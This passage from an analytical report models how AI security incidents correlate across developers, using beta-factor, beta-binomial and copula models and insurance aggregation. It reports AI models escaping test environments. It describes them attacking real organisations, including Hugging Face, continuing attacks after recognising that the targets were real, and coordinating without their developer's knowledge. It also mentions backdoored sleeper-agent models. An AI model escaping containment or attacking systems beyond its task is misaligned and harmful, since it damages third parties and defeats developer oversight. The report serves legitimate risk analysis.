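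The contradiction is less clear than Woodward suggests. Irregular may have meant that other testers also had problems with internet access, as Britain's AISI did. The claim about a single scenario is harder to defend, because Anthropic states that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The claim is true of the cases with the matching name, which Irregular's post mainly discusses.

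The same events can be counted as one supplier, at least three scenarios, four developers or nine incidents. Excluding Anthropic's fourth incident, the developers' figures add up to eight victim organisations: three for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. But Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so the eight probably include duplicates. If models from all four developers attacked that domain, the total falls to five.

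Estimating the chance of at least one incident requires counting causes, while estimating total harm requires counting victims. Suppose that an average year brings two faults, one that strikes four developers and one that strikes a single developer. If faults arrive independently, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. Treating the five resulting incidents as independent would overstate it as 1 − exp(−5), or 99%. If each incident costs $1 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, but counting only the two faults would give $2 million.

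Irregular's count is therefore better for estimating the chance that at least one incident happens, provided that the open connection really was one fault. Woodward's is better for estimating the expected damage and the number of organisations that need help.

Insurers settle the same question in their contracts with an aggregation clause, which determines when several losses count as one event. Suppose a testing firm has liability insurance that pays up to $10 million per event, and four customers each claim $4 million. If the claims count as one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If they count as four, it pays $16 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers who cover AI should specify which shared factors make losses a single event.

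Public incident registers can give a worse count than either side of this dispute. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries and has two entries for a single Meta incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) includes changes to another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes an event without damage. A third entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases. A fourth, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), adds an attack with a different cause. Anyone who counted entries would count Meta's incident four times and could not tell from the total that three other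 developers had used the same testing firm.

When incidents share a cause, detecting one also makes the others more likely to be detected. Once Anthropic had found the open connection, Irregular could check its other customers' tests, and it told the affected developers within days. Publication took much longer. Irregular said that it had timed its August post to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google did not comment until five weeks later, so anyone counting the affected developers in August would have found only three.

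### The beta-factor model

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have modelled common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several units, because reactors depend on backup equipment. Suppose a plant has three emergency generators, and each has a 1% chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as contaminated fuel, they fail together about one time in a thousand.

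The simplest model of this is the beta-factor model. It divides each unit's failure rate λ into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike every unit together, and the rest, (1 − β)λ, comes from causes that strike that unit alone. With N developers, there are N separate streams of individual causes and one stream of shared causes, so the expected number of causes in a year is

N(1 − β)λ + βλ,

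and the chance of at least one incident is

P = 1 − exp(−[N(1 − β) + β]λ).

If ten developers each have a rate of 0.05 incidents a year and β is 0.3, individual causes arrive at a rate of 0.035 per developer, or 0.35 for all ten, and shared causes arrive at a rate of 0.015. The total is 0.365, which gives a 30.6% chance of at least one incident in a year, compared with 39.3% if all causes were individual. The chance that all ten developers are hit in the same year rises from about 10⁻¹³ to about 1.5%.

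The next table shows the same ten developers with other values of β. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Share of each developer's rate from shared causes (β) | At least one developer hit | Three or more hit | All ten hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3% | 1.1% | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1 | 36.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 30.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The expected number of incidents is 0.5 in every row. Even a small β greatly changes the last column but barely changes the first. A nuclear engineer worries about the last column because a reactor is safe as long as one generator starts. Someone who fears the theft of a single copy of dangerous model weights worries about the first column, where a shared cause appears to reduce the risk.

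An analyst can estimate β from a record by dividing the number of incidents from shared causes by the number of all incidents. Suppose we count the Irregular case as one incident for each of the four developers and add only OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which had a different cause. Four of the five incidents then have a shared cause, and β is 80%. If we instead add the 80 losses of control that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to, β falls to about 5%. Both estimates are weak because they rest on one shared cause, and the second also compares incidents that reached the public with cases that mostly did not.

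The Irregular case also fits the model imperfectly. The fault affected four developers but, as far as anyone outside the firm knows, not the rest of the industry. Statistical models of partly correlated incidents can represent such intermediate cases. The fault was also a standing weakness rather than a sudden event. Anthropic's known incidents go back to January, while Google's happened in May. Counting by year would show four developers hit together, but counting by week might show no coincidence. Incidents spread over several months are also easier for a response team to handle than four on the same day.

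The consequences of the same fault also differed in severity. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after recognising that it had entered real systems. One of Anthropic's models also stopped, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs in which it recognised that the target was real. The developers shared a cause of incidents, but the chance that an incident does serious harm, called s in the discussion of laboratory escapes, still depended on the model.

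### Limits that hold under any dependence

An analyst who can't estimate β can still put limits on the aggregate probability. If p₁ to p_N are the developers' own probabilities for some period, then however their incidents are connected,

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

The probability of an incident at one or more developers is at least the riskiest developer's probability, because an incident there is an incident somewhere. It is at most the sum of all the developers' probabilities, because the sum counts every overlap more than once. If the sum exceeds 100%, the upper limit is 100%.

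If ten developers each have a 5% chance of an incident in a given year, the aggregate probability lies between 5%, if incidents always strike all ten together, and 50%, if no two developers are ever hit in the same year. If two developers are at 20% and eight at 1.25%, the limits are 20% and 50%. The range is narrower because the aggregate probability is always at least as high as the weakest developer's.

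The range widens over longer periods. A developer with an independent 5% chance of an incident each year has a 22.6% chance of at least one over five years. For ten such developers, the chance that at least one has an incident is therefore between 22.6% and 100%. If each year is independent of the others for the whole group, we can apply the one-year limits of 5% and 50% to each year and combine them, which narrows the range slightly to between 22.6% and 96.9%. That range is still almost useless for planning, so analysts also make assumptions about dependence.

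Knowing how the developers' risks are connected can lower the upper limit. If shared causes are the only connection between the ten developers, the upper limit for one year is 40.1%, the figure for independent risks, rather than 50%. Thieves who choose between targets can push the probability above 40.1%, so an analyst has to rule them out before using that figure as the limit. Ruling them out is reasonable for faults in test environments but not for the theft of weights.

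When incidents are very rare, the sum of the developers' individual probabilities is a good cautious estimate of the chance of at least one incident. For ten developers with a 0.1% chance each, the sum is 1%, and the formula for independent developers gives 0.996%. When incidents are this rare, assuming independence overstates the risk if the developers share a cause of incidents, and understates it only slightly if thieves choose between targets.

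### A new supplier can add risk

Shared suppliers make incidents at different developers coincide, which makes the industry safer only if each developer's own probability of an incident stays the same.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent rate of 0.05 incidents a year, and all of them then hire the same testing firm. Once every fifty years on average, the firm makes an error that causes an incident at all ten. Each developer's rate rises to 0.07, and the expected number of incidents a year across the group rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected number of separate causes rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, so the chance of at least one incident in a year rises from 39.3% to 40.5%. An analyst who started with the new rate of 0.07 and assumed independence would get 50.3%, and by comparing that with 40.5% might wrongly report that sharing a supplier had lowered the risk by about ten percentage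 points.

The chance of at least one incident can fall if the supplier replaces a risk that developers already had. Suppose 0.02 of each developer's 0.05 came from in-house testing, and the shared firm is as careful as the in-house teams were. Each developer's rate stays at 0.05, but ten separate chances of a testing error become one. The expected number of causes falls to 0.32 and the chance of at least one incident to 27.4%.

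If the shared firm in the second example made 0.2 errors a year, ten times the rate of each in-house team, the chance of at least one incident would return to its original 39.3%. But each developer's rate would have risen from 0.05 to 0.23, and the expected number of incidents from 0.5 to 2.3. Judging the firm only by the chance of at least one incident would miss these increases.

Irregular's testing probably replaced some risk that developers would have faced in-house and also added new risk. OpenAI's own test environment failed in July 2026, so testing in-house would not have removed the risk. But Anthropic says it uses outside partners because they offer more diverse environments than it could build alone, which suggests that some of the tests, and the exposure they created, would not have happened otherwise.

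A shared supplier makes repairs easier. Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That decision removed the same weakness for every customer at once, whereas four in-house teams would each have had to find and fix their own.

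Common standards would have a similar effect. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners unacceptable and asked for federal rules on testing and containment. Good rules would lower every developer's probability of an incident, but they would also make developers more alike, so an attack or accident that the rules did not anticipate would be more likely to affect all of them.

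### Testers, cloud hosts and shared software

Like Irregular, AISI works with several developers. In its July test, the Anthropic and OpenAI models that took unsanctioned actions shared an environment and had the same unclear instructions about internet access. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. The environment was a common cause, but this action also depended on what the other developer's model had done first.

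A breach at a cloud host can spread to its customers, and then to their customers. Greig reports that in the second of the two Fireworks AI breaches, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and used it to reach Fireworks the next day. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, so a fault at one host could in principle have affected many companies, although Fireworks says only some customers' data was involved. The earlier breach was a separate attack, so only the second counts towards the share of incidents that came through a common supplier.

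Businesses that use AI share the same few developers as suppliers. Trout and colleagues put the share of deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80%, and warn of correlated losses. A business that spread its work across ten AI products could still see eight of them fail together. Insurers call this accumulation risk, meaning that many policies that look separate cover the same underlying failure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from an upstream provider's failure because such losses are currently uninsurable.

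Software packages spread faults even more widely, because companies often install them automatically. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Claude had not chosen any of them as a target. This was one incident by cause and up to 15 by affected system. The services that distribute packages are a larger shared dependency, because an altered package on one of them could reach many developers at once. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, a community-run service for the Ruby programming language, in May 2026, but describes no spread of this kind.

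A tool shared by several developers is a common cause of incidents only when a fault in it reaches more than one of them. thezvi says in *AI #192*, a weekly commentary, that security testers gained access to Anthropic's internal Slack, a workplace messaging service, through flaws in third-party products, and that OpenAI also relies on Slack. OpenAI was exposed to the same danger if the flaws were in Slack or in an add-on that both companies use, but not if they were in something only Anthropic had connected to Slack. Estimating β from a list of each developer's suppliers would therefore overstate it unless the list also showed which parts of each system the supplier controls.

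A break-in at a data contractor can also affect several developers at once. Developers rely on a limited number of specialist firms for data labelling, evaluation and security testing, according to insider.gr's *Η Irregular στο επίκεντρο των περιστατικών με «ανεξέλεγκτα» μοντέλα AI*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage. A contractor that prepares training data for five developers may hold confidential material from all five. If somebody copies its files, that single break-in causes an incident at each developer, even though nothing went wrong inside any of them. Under the definitions used here, the contractor's storage is a facility that the five share.

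Staff who move between companies create a weaker connection between developers. An engineer who has worked for two developers may take secrets from both, causing two incidents. Such an engineer can affect only the developers they have worked for, so this is much less likely than a supplier's fault to affect ten at once. Most insider cases involve only one developer, as when Linwei Ding took secrets from Google. New employees also bring habits with them, which can make several developers' incident rates rise or fall together without any shared fault.

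### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know whose it was, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. The attack came from two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* reports that they had been taking an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face in search of the solutions.

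The fault at Irregular did not cause this incident. OpenAI ran the test itself, and its models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the models at Irregular used a connection that was already open. OpenAI has said that the two cases are separate, but several reports combined them. The Next Web (2026) included Hugging Face in a single story about Irregular, and ITPro wrote that every incident revealed so far had involved Irregular's test environment. An analyst who relied on these reports would attribute all of OpenAI's known incidents to a shared supplier and conclude that one repair had dealt with them.

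Much of what went wrong was specific to OpenAI, which had designed the environment, chosen the models and set the test. Its agents used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge, according to Fortune (2026), and nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack before it reached another company. Better monitoring at Anthropic or Google would not have changed this. In the beta-factor model, these failures count toward OpenAI's individual share of the rate.

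Other parts of the incident were less specific to OpenAI. If other developers built their test environments with the same software, they had the same flaw until somebody repaired it, and they avoided an incident only because no model exploited it. Developers around the world also use Hugging Face to store and exchange models and data, so a more destructive attack on it could have caused incidents at many of them. Other developers also commonly turn off a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, as OpenAI did.

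Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls the attack "just a matter of time" in her commentary *Helen Toner*. If she is right, the main cause was the growing ability of AI models, which affects every leading developer. This would differ from a common-cause failure because more capable models raise all the developers' incident rates together, but each incident still needs its own weak environment and mistake. Repairing OpenAI's environment would then do little for the other developers, whereas Irregular's repair removed a weakness from several developers' tests at once.

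OpenAI also had other incidents besides the attack. The company later said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*. These cases may have shared a few internal causes, such as weak monitoring of test environments. A fault that causes thirty incidents at one developer greatly increases the expected harm, but it adds only one to the number of developers hit.

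## Statistical models of partly correlated incidents

Developers have only some of their software, methods and attackers in common, so one fault can affect several developers but not the rest, as the fault at Irregular apparently did. Neither the assumption of independence nor the beta-factor model describes such a case.

A complete description of how incidents are correlated would need a probability for every combination of developers that could have an incident in a given year. Ten developers have 1,024 combinations, and no incident record could provide enough data to estimate that many probabilities, so statisticians use models with only two or three parameters.

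*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) separates three kinds of cyber risk. Idiosyncratic risks, such as an internal error, affect one firm. Systematic risks come from weaknesses that several firms share, such as using the same software. Systemic risks spread from firm to firm by contagion. The models in this section describe systematic risks, where one incident doesn't cause another.

### The beta-binomial model

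The correlation ρ between incidents at two developers is 0 if they are independent and 1 if incidents always hit both or neither. If each developer has probability p,

ρ = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If two developers each have a 5% chance of an incident and the correlation between their incidents is 0.1, the chance that both have one is 0.725%, compared with 0.25% under independence. If one has an incident, the other's probability rises from 5% to 14.5%.

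The beta-binomial model extends this to any number of developers. Each year, chance sets a single probability of an incident for all of them, high in a bad year and low in a good one. Given that probability, developers succeed or fail independently. The yearly probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called u and v. The chance that exactly k of N developers have an incident is

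P(k) = C(N, k) × B(u + k, v + N − k) / B(u, v),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k developers from N, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average probability is u/(u + v), and the correlation is 1/(u + v + 1).

For ten developers with an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.1 (both invented), u is 0.45 and v is 8.55. The chance that none has an incident is then a product of ten fractions:

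P(0) = 8.55/9 × 9.55/10 × … × 17.55/18 = 70.0%.

The first fraction is the 95% chance that one developer gets through the year without an incident. If it does, the chance for the second developer is 95.5%, because the first result suggests that risk is lower that year for all developers. If the first nine have no incident, the chance for the tenth is 97.5%. If incidents were independent, every fraction would be 95%.

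A modest correlation lowers the chance of at least one incident from 40.1% to 30.0%, but raises the chance that three or more developers are hit from 1.2% to 4.9%.

The same mathematics applies whether the common probability varies randomly from year to year or is fixed but unknown, but the two cases give different results over several years. The chance of at least one incident in five years is 83% if the probability is drawn anew each year, and about 58% if one unknown probability applies to all five years.

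### A shared hidden condition

The one-factor model says more about how a bad year arises. Each developer i gets a security score

Xᵢ = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ,

where Z is a condition that all developers share, such as the skill of that year's attackers, and Eᵢ is the developer's own luck. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer has an incident if its score falls below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time.

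The number r is the correlation between scores, which is higher than the correlation between incidents. An r of about 0.31 produces the incident correlation of 0.1 used above. Each developer then has a 2.4% chance of an incident when the shared condition is average, 9.5% when it is one standard deviation worse, and 26% when it is two standard deviations worse.

The next table compares this model with the beta-binomial and with a version of the beta-factor model. In every row, each developer has a 5% marginal probability of an incident, and in the last three rows the correlation between any two developers is 0.1. In the last row, a shared fault with a yearly probability of about 0.5% causes incidents at all ten developers, and each developer also has its own 4.5% chance of an incident. All the inputs are illustrative.

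| Model | At least one hit | Three or more hit | All ten hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent developers | 40.1% | 1.2% | about 10⁻¹¹% |
| Beta-binomial | 30.0% | 4.9% | 0.0003% |
| One factor, normal scores | 30.6% | 4.7% | 0.001% |
| Rare fault that strikes all ten | 37.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The beta-binomial and one-factor models nearly agree on the first two columns, but the rare-fault model gives very different results with the same average and correlation. Reporting only that incidents have a correlation of 0.1 therefore omits an important fact, which is whether the correlation comes from many slightly bad years or a few disastrous ones.

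### Copulas and joint extremes

A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. For developers A and B with probabilities p_A and p_B,

P(both) = C(p_A, p_B),

where C now stands for the copula. For independent developers, C simply multiplies the two probabilities. If incidents coincide as often as possible, C returns the smaller one. The advantage over the beta-binomial is that a careless developer and a careful one can keep their own probabilities while the copula supplies the connection.

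The one-factor model with normal scores uses a Gaussian copula, in which connections weaken as events become rarer. At the extreme, even strongly correlated scores behave as if they were independent. Suppose the correlation between A's and B's scores is 0.3. If A's score is 3 standard deviations below average, B's expected score is only 0.9 below, so B would need a further drop of 2.1 from its own bad luck to score as low as A. If A's score is 6 below, B would need a further drop of 4.2, which is far less likely.

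A t copula adds a second shared quantity, a random multiplier that scales every developer's score in a given year. An extreme score at A suggests that the multiplier is large, which makes an extreme score at B more likely. The multiplier varies more when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. The table shows the probability of an incident at B given one at A, when their scores have a correlation of 0.3.

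| Each developer's own probability | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 17% |
| Approaching zero | 0 | 0 | 16% |

The 16% in the last row is called tail dependence, and a Gaussian copula has none. If real incidents cluster in the worst years, an analyst who fits a Gaussian copula to ordinary years will understate the chance of several rare incidents at once. This matters more for thefts of model weights than for breaches of customer data, because thefts are rarer. A t copula can also be wrong, because it assumes tail dependence and requires the analyst to choose the degrees of freedom.

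### What cyber insurers have measured

Correlated losses can ruin an insurer even if it has priced every policy correctly. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) gives the example of 200 insured firms, each with a 20% chance of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $5.7 million, and a $100 million total is practically impossible. If a common event, such as a newly found flaw in standard software, determines 30% of each firm's loss probability, the insurer faces a real risk of losing $100 million, more than twice the premiums it would collect by charging each firm its expected loss.

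*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006), as summarised by Cybersecurity Wiki, distinguishes correlation among the computers inside one firm from correlation between firms. A worm that exploits a common operating system produces both. An insider attack can disable many systems at one firm but rarely affects other firms.

*On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), a companion paper by the same two researchers, explains that correlation within a firm influences whether it wants insurance, and correlation between firms influences what the insurer charges. By that reasoning, insider attacks should be among the easier risks to insure, because a single attack can badly hurt one firm without affecting the insurer's other customers. For AI developers, correlation within a company affects how much harm one incident does, while correlation between companies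 affects the aggregate probability.

Böhme and Kataria also looked for correlation in records of attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that imitate vulnerable machines. They compared the beta-binomial and one-factor models. Using a t copula, they found positive dependence between the attack activity at 35 honeypots around the world. Böhme and colleagues point out that these records track threats rather than losses.

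Incidents can be much less correlated than the attacks that cause them. Suppose attackers are active everywhere in half of all years and quiet everywhere in the other half, so attack activity is perfectly correlated across developers. If each developer has a 9% chance of an incident in an active year and a 1% chance in a quiet one, the correlation between incidents is only 0.03. This is because most developers avoid an incident even in an active year, and incidents within a given year are independent across developers. Applying a correlation measured on attacks to incidents would therefore overstate how correlated the incidents are.

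Later researchers applied copulas to the few available records of actual incidents. According to *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?* (Zeller and Scherer, 2024), such studies describe dependence without explaining its source. *Cyberinsurance pricing models*, a 2025 article in the British Actuarial Journal, calls the empirical support for cyber-risk models in general "egregiously low".

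Zeller and Scherer model shared weaknesses directly. Some incidents in their model come from a weakness at one company, and others from an event that exploits the same weakness at several. They conclude that an insurer that collects claims data naively will underestimate how strongly losses are connected, even if it prices each policy correctly.

For example, suppose a fault produces claims at four companies, and the insurer's staff have a 50% chance of tracing each claim to it, independently of the others. The insurer pays and records all four claims, so its average cost is right. But it links a pair of claims only when staff trace both, which happens 25% of the time, so the recorded rate of joint losses is a quarter of the true one. This error is larger than the one in the earlier discussion of detection, where finding half of all incidents halved the observed rate, even though only causes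 are missing from the record here.

Some causes are much easier to trace than others. Zeller and Scherer contrast two sets of flaws in Microsoft products from 2021. Attacks through Exchange, an email server, hit an estimated 60,000 victims within a few months and received wide publicity, so insurers could easily recognise the claims. Flaws in Windows printing software could let an intruder in long before any damage occurred on another system, so an insurer might never connect the resulting claims. Thefts of model weights through a shared flaw could resemble the printing case, because copies may come to light at different times or not at all.

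### What could make AI developers fail together

Developers can have correlated incidents without sharing a supplier, because they build their models in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes training on human judgements of a model's answers as a default step in building many language models. If that method fails to correct some kind of misbehaviour, models from several companies may share it.

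Dung and Mai ask how far AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques, including training on feedback from people or other AI systems, debates between AI systems before a human judge, and direct changes to a model's internal representations, against seven general failure modes. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One is that developers are unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as lower performance. Another is that AI abilities advance suddenly or beyond the level at which a technique works. Based on theoretical analysis rather than measurement, they tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared, although the techniques also differ notably.

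In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if the techniques always fail together. For cases in between, the beta-binomial model can be used to calculate the chance. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about one in 59,000, roughly 170,000 times the chance under independence.

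An analyst who found that every company relied on the same few techniques would have to raise both the estimated probability of an incident at each company and the estimated correlation between companies. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in unusual circumstances over a more reliable one that fails when other techniques do.

Some experimental evidence supports shared failures. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to misbehave whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. Three standard safety methods together might not be enough to remove the behaviour. Attacks may also work on many models. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) lists an exploit that spreads through the tools AI systems use as one of its catastrophe scenarios. Gomes writes about the cost of subscriptions rather than security,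 but such an exploit could cause incidents at several developers.

The tests described earlier suggest that models can behave differently in the same situation. Only two of the seven models in the British AI Security Institute's challenge took unsanctioned action, and in Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, two newer models took severely harmful action much less often than Mythos 5. These results are evidence against all leading models failing together, though each comes from a single setting and some of the British runs influenced others.

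Measuring the correlation requires many different scenarios. Suppose two models each fail in 50 of 1,000 scenarios. If their failures are unrelated, they should both fail in the same two or three scenarios. Seven shared failures would indicate a correlation of about 0.1. Researchers can repeat this test as often as they like, but they can observe each year of security incidents at real companies only once.

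But correlation between models is distinct from correlation between companies' defences. An AI system leaves its test environment only if the environment has an opening and the model takes it. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of an opening in a given year and its model takes an opening half the time, which gives the usual 5% chance of an incident. The table shows the correlation between incidents at two developers. "Alike" means that in some years both models would take an opening and in other years neither would.

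| | Models respond separately | Models respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer has its own openings | 0 | 0.05 |
| The same fault opens both environments | 0.47 | 1 |

If the companies' environments fail independently, even models that always behave alike produce a correlation of only 0.05 between incidents at different companies. A shared fault raises the correlation much more, and similar models then raise it further. For thefts by outsiders, a company's defences matter more than its model's behaviour, so measured similarities between models are little help in estimating the chance that several companies have their weights stolen.

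### Ten developers and five years

The correlation between companies' incidents is very hard to estimate because the record is short. Suppose we have watched ten developers for five years and know that each one's average chance of an incident is 5% a year. The table gives the chance of each of three invented records under three correlations, using a beta-binomial model that draws a new probability each year. Records with incidents specify the years when they occurred.

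| Five-year record | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers hit, in different years | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Two developers hit, in the same year | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| No incidents | 7.7% | 16.8% | 33.4% |

If the two incidents fall in the same year, correlations of 0.1 and 0.3 fit equally well, and independence fits a little over half as well. If they fall in different years, independence fits best, although even a correlation of 0.3 remains possible by the usual 95% standard. The best-fitting model can therefore depend on whether one incident happened in late December or early January.

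Correlation between developers raises the chance of several incidents in one year. Incidents at three or more developers in the same year should occur about once in 87 years if the developers are independent and once in 20 years if the correlation is 0.1. Five years of observation can't distinguish between those rates, and over a longer period the developers and their defences would have changed.

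A high correlation best fits the record with no incidents, because it makes years without incidents common. Insurers once reasoned similarly. Böhme and colleagues report that a lack of cyber claims in the 1990s raised fears of accumulated risk and of a "cyber hurricane", and that reinsurers, which insure insurers, stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s.

Another, simpler explanation for a quiet record is that the average probability is lower than we assumed. Ten independent developers with a 2.2% yearly probability have the same 33.4% chance of five quiet years as ten developers at 5% with a correlation of 0.3. Both models give a 19.7% chance of at least one incident next year, but the chance that three or more developers have an incident is 0.1% in the independent model and 7.2% in the correlated one. A record of quiet years therefore helps us estimate the chance of at least one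 incident, but barely helps us estimate the chance of several.

More data from the same companies would not necessarily solve the problem. Böhme and colleagues describe a result showing that when a few members of a network have most of the connections, nobody can calculate the distribution of total losses from a random sample of members. An insurer with competitors may see only such a sample. A sample of AI developers that left out their main cloud host would similarly lack a highly connected member.

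Gomes faces the same limit with AI catastrophes. Too few losses have been recorded to estimate tail dependence, so he suggests borrowing estimates from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model updates. He mistakenly lists the Gaussian copula among the tools that produce tail dependence. Borrowed estimates are better than none, but a cloud outage is an accident that everybody notices immediately, while a theft of model weights is deliberate and may not be noticed right away.

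### Scenarios and limits on exposure

Insurers who can't estimate the correlation ρ can still limit their losses from a breach at a shared cloud host if they know which host each developer uses. Suppose an insurer sells policies of up to $20 million each to ten developers, eight of which use the same host. A breach at the host that affected all eight could cost the insurer $160 million, whatever its probability. If the insurer can afford to lose only $100 million to one event, it can insure no more than five of the host's customers at that limit, or all eight for up to $12.5 million each.

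For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track their exposure in this way and that specialists develop formal catastrophe scenarios, covering single points of failure, concentrated supply chains and failures that emerge among many interacting AI agents. They also want regulators to commission such scenarios. Tracking is difficult now because most of the risk from AI agents falls under general policies that don't mention AI, so insurers may not know how much of it they cover.

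Analysts can use scenarios to build an aggregate probability too. Suppose ten developers each have a 3% yearly chance of an incident from causes of their own. A breach at a cloud host has a 1% chance and would strike six of them, and a flaw in shared software has a 2% chance and would strike four. If all these causes are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ × 0.99 × 0.98 = 28.5%.

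The chance that three or more developers are hit is 3.2%, compared with 0.3% without the two shared causes. The scenario method directly represents causes that only some developers share, and readers can see how each assumption contributes to the result. However, the 1% and 2% probabilities are based on judgement, and the list of scenarios may omit the event that actually happens.

Some scenarios would cause losses larger than any private insurance limit. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure one another through a jointly owned fund, backed by governments and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. Böhme and colleagues note a concern that using such bonds for cyber risk might let some investors profit from an attack.

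## Rates that change and incidents that lead to others

The scenario method, like the earlier models, gives each cause a fixed yearly probability. AI developers' incident rates are unlikely to stay fixed for five years, because AI models, attackers and defences all change. An incident can also raise the rate by helping an attacker make a second attack, or lower it by prompting a developer to repair its systems.

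### Adding up a changing rate

The Poisson model needs only one alteration to handle a rate that changes over time. Instead of multiplying one rate by the exposure, we add up the rate over the whole period and over all developers:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−accumulated rate).

The table applies this to ten developers that each start at 0.01 incidents a year, or 1%. The inputs are illustrative, and the doubling in the second row is not a forecast.

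| Each developer's rate in years 1 to 5 | Accumulated rate for all ten | At least one incident in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% | 3.1 | 95.5% |
| 1%, 2%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 1.5 | 77.7% |
| 1%, halving every year | 0.19 | 17.6% |

When the rate doubles every year, the fifth year contributes more than half of the accumulated rate, so the early years are weak evidence about the later ones. The ten developers have a 50% chance of no incidents in the first three years and a 91% chance of at least one in the next two. After three years without an incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10% per developer per year. That limit is correct for the average rate over those three years, but the rate in year five is 16%.

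### Capability growth is not an incident rate

AI models are rapidly getting better at cyberattacks. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have significantly outperformed that trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

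Using these doubling times for the incident rate would be a mistake. A rate of 1% a year that doubled every 4.7 months would grow about 7,000-fold in five years, to some 70 incidents per developer per year. With the eight-month doubling time, the rate would reach 1.8. AISI says that its curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction.

A time horizon measures whether a model can finish an assigned task. An incident also requires an opening, a model or attacker that takes it, and a defence that fails to respond, and none of these necessarily becomes twice as common when the time horizon doubles. Many attacks don't need the extra skill. Anthropic says that the models in its first three incidents used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. The ability to work for longer may have mattered more, because a model that stops after an hour has less time to stray into a real company's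 systems. Anthropic reports that each run in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Given an opportunity to misbehave, more capable models do so more often in some tests and less often in others. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In Anthropic's simulated test, the newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5.

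More direct evidence shows that exposure has grown. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and by July 2026 it had to review 141,006 runs with a possible route to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company judged its exposure to be growing faster than its defences. It was running many more autonomous agents, and Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

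### Are outside attacks becoming more frequent?

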